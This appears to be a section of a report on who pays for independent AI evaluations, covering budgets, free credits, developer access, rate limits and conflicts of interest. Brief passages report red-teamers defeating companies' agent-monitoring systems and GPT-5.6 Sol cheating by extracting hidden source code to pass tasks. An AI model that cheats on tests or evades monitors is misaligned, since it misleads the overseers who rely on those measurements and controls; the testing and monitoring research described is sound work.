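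Model developers have the least trouble paying. EvalEval says evaluation looks like a rounding error beside a training run that costs $50 million to $100 million. The $687,000 evaluation would add about 1% to that bill, and a developer that runs its own model pays the cost of computing rather than the list price. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to a new British biosecurity lab, which is more than the government's addition to AISI's budget.

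Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, suggested it would not be crazy to measure the benchmarking budget as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. Even expensive tests would be a small percentage, but that wouldn't help outside testers unless they received some of the revenue.

### The bills beside the budgets

This table compares the $687,000 evaluation with the money available to several kinds of outside tester. Amounts converted from pounds use the exchange rate implied by the AISI announcement. The university row uses the largest grant from AISI's Challenge Fund, described below.

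| Organization | Money | One evaluation, $687,000 | Four a year, $2.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £60 million ($80 million), planned for 2026/27 | 0.9% | 3% |
| CAISI, if Congress grants the request | $28 million, fiscal 2027 | 2.5% | 10% |
| CAISI | $10 million appropriation, fiscal 2026 | 7% | 27% |
| METR | $8.2 million spent in 2024 | 8% | 33% |
| Epoch AI | $600,000 grant for computing | 115% | 460% |
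| University project | £200,000 ($268,000) grant | 256% | 1,020% |

None of these organizations could spend its whole budget on one evaluation, and the Epoch AI row leaves out Epoch AI's general funds. Still, the government institutes and METR could occasionally pay for an expensive evaluation. A university project couldn't pay for even one, but its grant would cover the cheaper ten-model evaluation, at $144,660, with more than $120,000 left over.

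### HAL's pause

HAL has stopped adding new models. EvalEval mentions this pause just before writing that many evaluators are "already priced out", which could give readers the impression that HAL ran out of money and that universities can't keep up.

Princeton University instead attributes the pause to the team's move to reliability work, which is also expensive. Rabanser and colleagues' study, which shares authors with HAL, took about two thirds as many rollouts as the original leaderboard, not counting those on altered tasks. A team without money could not have done that. More money or more staff might have let the team keep the leaderboard going at the same time, so the pause is poor evidence about cost.

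### Staff and access

Hiring is a bigger problem for METR than model fees. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, calls growing the team the "central constraint" on doing more and better research. METR competes for researchers with AI companies, whose pay has risen steeply, and Barnes says fundraising limits recruitment to some degree. The technical staff named in METR's 2024 filing earned between $145,000 and $244,000.

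Governments have the same difficulty. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that people who can test models would easily earn more in the private sector. The pool of AI researchers outside industry was shrinking before agents existed. EvalEval cites a study that found about 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

Adamczewski was the main person on MirrorCode with much engineering experience, and he thinks the project would have gone a lot faster with three engineers. At IFP's rate, the $2.7 million for a year of expensive testing would employ about eight people.

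Some of the most useful checks need hardly any tokens by comparison. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic for METR's first Frontier Risk Report, trying to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's own agents, and succeeded with modest effort. The test required a skilled person and the company's permission, which a bigger computing budget would not have bought.

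EvalEval is therefore right that a lack of money limits independent testing, but the larger testers need money mostly for salaries, so cheaper tokens won't fix their shortage.

### Money from outside the companies

Foundations pay for most of the nonprofit work. Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and three Princeton programs fund HAL, and OpenAI and Google provided credits for model use. METR's many donors include the Audacious Project, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

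Epoch AI depends heavily on a single donor. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million, or 96%, of the about $50 million in donations since 2022 that Epoch AI lists with amounts. The next largest donor gave $646,000. This money is independent of the companies whose models Epoch AI tests, but Coefficient Giving also funds HAL, so a change in its priorities could affect two of the main public sources of benchmark results.

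Some grants fund specific projects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who used to work at OpenAI, gave Epoch AI $200,000 in January 2025 to pilot a new benchmark. Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 that March to improve FrontierMath. A medium-sized foundation could easily afford grants of this size, but $70,000 would pay one person at METR's 2024 salaries for only a few months.

Governments also fund outside testers. METR receives money from AISI and has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. AISI also launched a £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security research, with up to £200,000 for each project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for at least 25 projects, though evaluation would be only part of the research the fund covers.

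Public supercomputers can replace some rented GPUs. DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026 mentions the launch of one, Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol. Free time on such a machine would let researchers run open-weight models without paying a provider, and would remove the $2,700 in GPU time from the original MLE-bench bill. It would not cover the fees for closed models, which came to $38,370 for Claude Code's full run on the same benchmark.

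### Sharing logs instead of repeating runs

EvalEval's main remedy is for organizations to stop paying for the same run several times. A company tests a model, a university group repeats part of the test, an auditor pays for the versions it cares about, and a journalist checks the leaderboard. Each typically publishes only one accuracy figure, so the next group can't see the scaffold, the prompt or what happened on each task.

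The coalition's Every Eval Ever project gives evaluators a common format for the missing details. The project consists of a schema for describing an evaluation, software that checks files against it, and converters for logs from widely used testing tools, including Inspect AI and the one built for HELM. A repository on Hugging Face holds results from dozens of contributors. EvalEval especially wants the expensive material, such as the full grading record of a PaperBench run or the tool calls from every rollout.

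HAL has already released material of this kind, in traces that include every model call. The team encrypts the traces to keep scrapers from collecting the answers for a later model's training data, and supplies a script to decrypt them.

Other researchers have reused HAL's results without needing to spend another $40,000 on model fees. Ndzomga used them to identify tasks an evaluator could drop, and Hardy and colleagues used HAL's rollouts to measure how reliably benchmarks rank models.

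EvalEval claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. This holds for benchmarks in which agents train models, because EvalEval knows of no general way to shrink those. Its own figures don't support the claim for agent benchmarks, where using every run twice halves the cost and Ndzomga's method cuts it by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

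New models come out so often that the savings shrink further. Suppose four groups each want a $9,500 PaperBench run. If they all want the same model, they can share one run and save $28,500. If they start three months apart and each wants the best model at the time, they need four runs and save nothing. HAL's newest models date from late 2025, so its traces can't show what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, though they are still useful for studying how agents fail or how much their costs vary.

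Sharing logs also works poorly for private tasks, because a full log reveals the task. This is why METR couldn't post everything from its own. A developer's logs only partly replace an outside run. Outsiders can check them for grading errors or cheating, but can't tell whether the developer left out runs that went badly.

Shared software stays useful for longer, because evaluators can reuse it for the next model. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it. Without such software, setting up a benchmark can take a person-week, which costs $6,000 at $150 an hour. That is more than the model fees for most of the full runs on HAL.

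## Free credits and company-granted access

Sharing logs and software makes outside testing cheaper, but testing an unreleased model requires its developer's consent. Developers often supply the tokens too. They offer four kinds of support: public credit programs that researchers can apply to, free tokens for an evaluator they have picked, early access to unreleased models, and paid contracts.

### Credit programs

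OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in credits for research on subjects such as alignment, robustness and misuse. OpenAI says the credits work on any of its publicly available models and expire after 12 months. Applicants must be actively affiliated with a university or other research organization. Nonprofits can apply for credits for research but not for their running costs, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

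OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants get their credits about four to six weeks later. Someone who applies just after the March review might wait until July. Anyone who runs out of credits must apply again. Users must ask separately for a higher rate limit, which is the maximum number of tokens or requests the provider accepts from an account per minute.

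OpenAI has also launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which focuses on model access, training and hands-on support, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Researchers still get the credits for a scaffold's automated calls from the older program.

Anthropic has two programs. Its External Researcher Access Program gives free credits for research on AI safety and alignment, but Anthropic won't use it to provide nonpublic or experimental models. The other, AI for Science, is mainly for biology and the life sciences, as Anthropic describes it, so most agent benchmarks probably wouldn't qualify. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* puts the grants at up to $20,000 a month. Applicants have to pass a biosecurity review, and Anthropic excludes those from some countries, including China, Russia and Iran. (Other reports of the launch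 gave the amount as $20,000 over six months, which would make the program a sixth as generous.)

Google Cloud has offered academics research credits of up to $5,000, or $1,000 for doctoral students. The credits apply to its cloud services, so they could help pay for sandboxes and GPUs as well as model fees.

The table compares two of these maximums with some of the bills described above. The bills only give a sense of scale, because OpenAI's credits can't be spent on Claude and Anthropic's can't be spent on GPT.

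| Evaluation | Bill | $1,000 covers | $20,000 covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, median full run on HAL | $122 | 8 runs | 163 runs |
| *The Last Ones*, ten attempts with Claude Opus | $850 | All ten | 23 sets of ten |
| AISI's full cyber evaluation, at $10 per rollout | $5,350 | 19% | 3 evaluations |
| PaperBench with o1, including the judge | $9,320 | 11% | 2 runs |
| MirrorCode, low estimate | $22,600 | 4% | 88% |
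| MLE-bench, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | $38,370 | 3% | 52% |

How much a grant covers depends on the model as much as the benchmark. OpenAI's maximum grant would cover about a third of the repriced Artificial Analysis bill at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, which bring the total to $2,844. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, the total is $711 and the grant would cover all of it.

A $1,000 grant covers a short benchmark or a pilot of 40 rollouts at $10 each, but not repeated trials on long tasks. A study that compares several companies' models needs a grant from each company.

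### METR's free tokens

METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, including payment for evaluations, but it does use "significant free tokens" from them, whose dollar value it doesn't give. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are among the companies that have provided tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the companies may be subsidizing work unrelated to testing their own models.

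METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and, in its reports on companies, to disclose any that remain. METR also bans donations from employees of frontier AI companies, including money that someone else gives at an employee's direction.

A second set of rules protects the companies' secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover models, METR's relationships with AI companies, and its funding. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. This presumably slows testing, since METR can't give the transcripts to just any colleague who is free.

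Free tokens for one evaluation probably aren't worth much to METR, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model. A time-horizon measurement takes about 1,000 rollouts, which would cost $10,000 at $10 each. According to its *Updates*, METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so it could easily pay for the tokens to test a released model.

Much of METR's evaluation work depends on developers' consent. Of the 15 model evaluation reports it lists from March 2023 to September 2026, METR wrote 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three are about DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose developers had released the weights for anyone to run.

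### What METR gets and what the company controls

For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Ordinary customers can't buy most of what METR received.

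In return, METR signed a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it reports making no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR therefore warns against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

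The terms of access have varied since then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

On October 15, five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require some redactions.

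| Work | What METR could use | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | Two versions of the model, raw chain of thought, questionnaire answers | Approve the summary and block conclusions based on nonpublic information |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Internal risk report | Veto or redact the review |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal risk report and extensive nonpublic data | Redact nonpublic information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

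The November assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind those conclusions.

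METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

### Rate limits and short testing windows

Free tokens help only if the evaluator has time to use them. In July 2026, Axios reported that outside testers often share a single connection to an unreleased model and quickly reach its usage cap. Some said they were given days instead of weeks to study a model before release.

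The number of rollouts that fit into a testing window is at most

> rollouts = rate limit × tester's share × length of window / tokens per rollout

If a developer allows 2 million tokens per minute and four testers share them equally, each tester gets 500,000 per minute. Over five days of access (7,200 minutes), each can use at most 3.6 billion tokens, and only by running agents nonstop for the whole period. If setup takes the first day and checking the results takes the last, the maximum falls to 2.16 billion tokens over the remaining three days.

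| Tokens per rollout | Where the number comes from | Rollouts in five days | Rollouts in three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | METR's limit in 2025 | 450 | 270 |
| 50 million | AISI's limit on its cyber evaluation | 72 | 43 |
| 100 million | AISI's limit on *The Last Ones* | 36 | 21 |
| 300 million | Rough estimate for Opus 4.7 rebuilding gotree | 12 | 7 |
| 10 billion | MirrorCode's limit | 0 | 0 |

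At this rate, METR's 1,000 rollouts would take 11 days if each used its full 8 million tokens, and AISI's 535 rollouts would take 37 days if each used 50 million. Rollouts often stop well short of the limit, so these are high estimates, but testers can't count on every agent finishing early.

Seventy-two rollouts are enough for one attempt at each of 72 tasks, or five attempts at each of 14. With the variances from the worked example on repeats, the standard error of the score would be about 6 points with 72 tasks and 11 points with 14. Repeated attempts would let a tester measure consistency too, but the average score would be very rough.

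At 85 cents per million tokens, roughly what Claude Opus cost in AISI's exercise, 3.6 billion tokens are worth $3,060. The rate limit therefore caps the value of the developer's gift, and even a well-funded evaluator can't get more tokens by paying for them.

The most useful question to ask the developer is whether the limit counts cached tokens, since some providers leave them out. If 96% of the input comes from the cache and only the rest counts, the same limit allows about 25 times as many rollouts, or 1,800 at 50 million tokens each. The evaluator would then probably hit another constraint first, such as the number of sandboxes or the time needed to read the results.

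A higher rate limit also can't shorten a single rollout by much, because the agent has to wait for each reply before taking its next step. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours, which fits in a five-day window, but MirrorCode's leaderboard allows up to seven days per rollout. As tasks get longer, a five-day window will rule out the most informative ones, even if the developer supplies unlimited tokens.

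METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had another problem that tokens couldn't solve. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
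|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Although METR had free tokens for the evaluation, it didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. To judge that the model was not far beyond others, it had to rely partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared from its own tests.

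Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that testing just before public release comes too late, because a smart, misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. Starting earlier would also give testers more time, though they would be studying a model that was still changing.

### Whether the support compromises the tester

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that developers share their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." He thinks this dependence explains the short windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks. An evaluator who embarrasses a company could get less time with its next model, or none. Worrying about this could affect what evaluators write, even if the company never threatens anyone.

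But an evaluator who rejects the company's terms can't test its models until the public has them, which is too late to influence the release.

METR has at least shown that an evaluator can criticize a company and keep its access. Anthropic could have vetoed the criticisms in the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but didn't. The reviewers called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

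Two weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It also found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In October, after three weeks of trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported several new vulnerabilities in it.

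These examples are good evidence against the idea that reviewers give praise in exchange for free tokens. They are weaker evidence that a veto is harmless, because a review that a company blocked might never become public. METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall judgment of the risk in both reviews, so neither shows what would happen if METR concluded that a company should stop training or withdraw a model.

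In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research argues that developers should pay evaluators a fair market price. It refuses work if the fee depends on the result, and it takes no grants or investments from companies it tests or expects to test. Staff with a financial interest in a company don't take part in evaluating it.

A contract makes the price explicit, and a client that pays for a thorough test has a reason to supply enough time and tokens. But the contracted evaluator can still hope for another contract next year. METR doesn't need the companies' fees, but it does need their permission, so both organizations have a reason to keep the developer happy.

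Anthropic's criteria are stricter than either arrangement in one respect. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR clearly meets the financial part, since it could buy the tokens for released models itself. It is harder to say whether METR is operationally independent, because it can't assess Anthropic's internal systems without Anthropic's equipment and data. Control over access gives a company much more influence over an evaluator than free tokens do, and a rule against accepting free tokens wouldn't affect access.

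### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Paying to build a benchmark can create a more serious conflict of interest than supplying tokens to run it. Epoch AI published FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the funder. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above any earlier model. Epoch AI updated the FrontierMath paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

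Few people noticed until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to it. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI then explained that the contract had barred the organization from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He acknowledged that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to inform the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch AI later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and said it was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see.

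No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. Its funding also didn't stop Epoch AI from publishing a lower score than OpenAI's headline number. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%, though OpenAI had probably used a different version of the model and more compute.

The main harm was to people who had to judge the 25% score without knowing that the company behind it had paid for the test and could see the answers. The only thing Epoch AI might have lost by disclosing this in November was the contract. METR's current terms with Anthropic are better on this point because METR can always disclose that Anthropic redacted something.

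### Who will pay for the new audits

So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to give outsiders access. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31.

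A company that hires an auditor normally pays the auditor, so this arrangement looks more like Apollo Research's than METR's. Anthropic's summary of the pledge doesn't specify how much access the auditors get or how many tokens they can use. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for choosing the people who may have to check them.

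Anthropic already works with METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An auditor could also do a lot of work without running any rollouts, by reading a company's records and interviewing its staff. That would be much cheaper than an agent evaluation, but it wouldn't independently measure what the model can do.

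Illinois has gone further than the Accord by making audits compulsory. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Because the duty falls on the developer, it will presumably pay for the audit, as companies do for financial ones. A yearly audit can check whether a developer follows its own procedures, but it is too infrequent to assess every model while it is in use, since OpenAI has replaced one after seven days.

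The European Commission published the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. The code also calls for evaluation teams to have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.

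Once a model is on the market, signatories have to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This access includes the model's chain of thought where available. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test and publish responsibly, which addresses Chan's worry more directly than any of the American arrangements do.

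The code doesn't define adequate access as a number of tokens. The free tokens for AISI's full cyber evaluation would be worth $5,350 to $32,100 per model, which is trivial for a developer but a lot for a university group. Testers have more than five days to test a released model, so they could finish the whole evaluation even at the rate limit in the example above.
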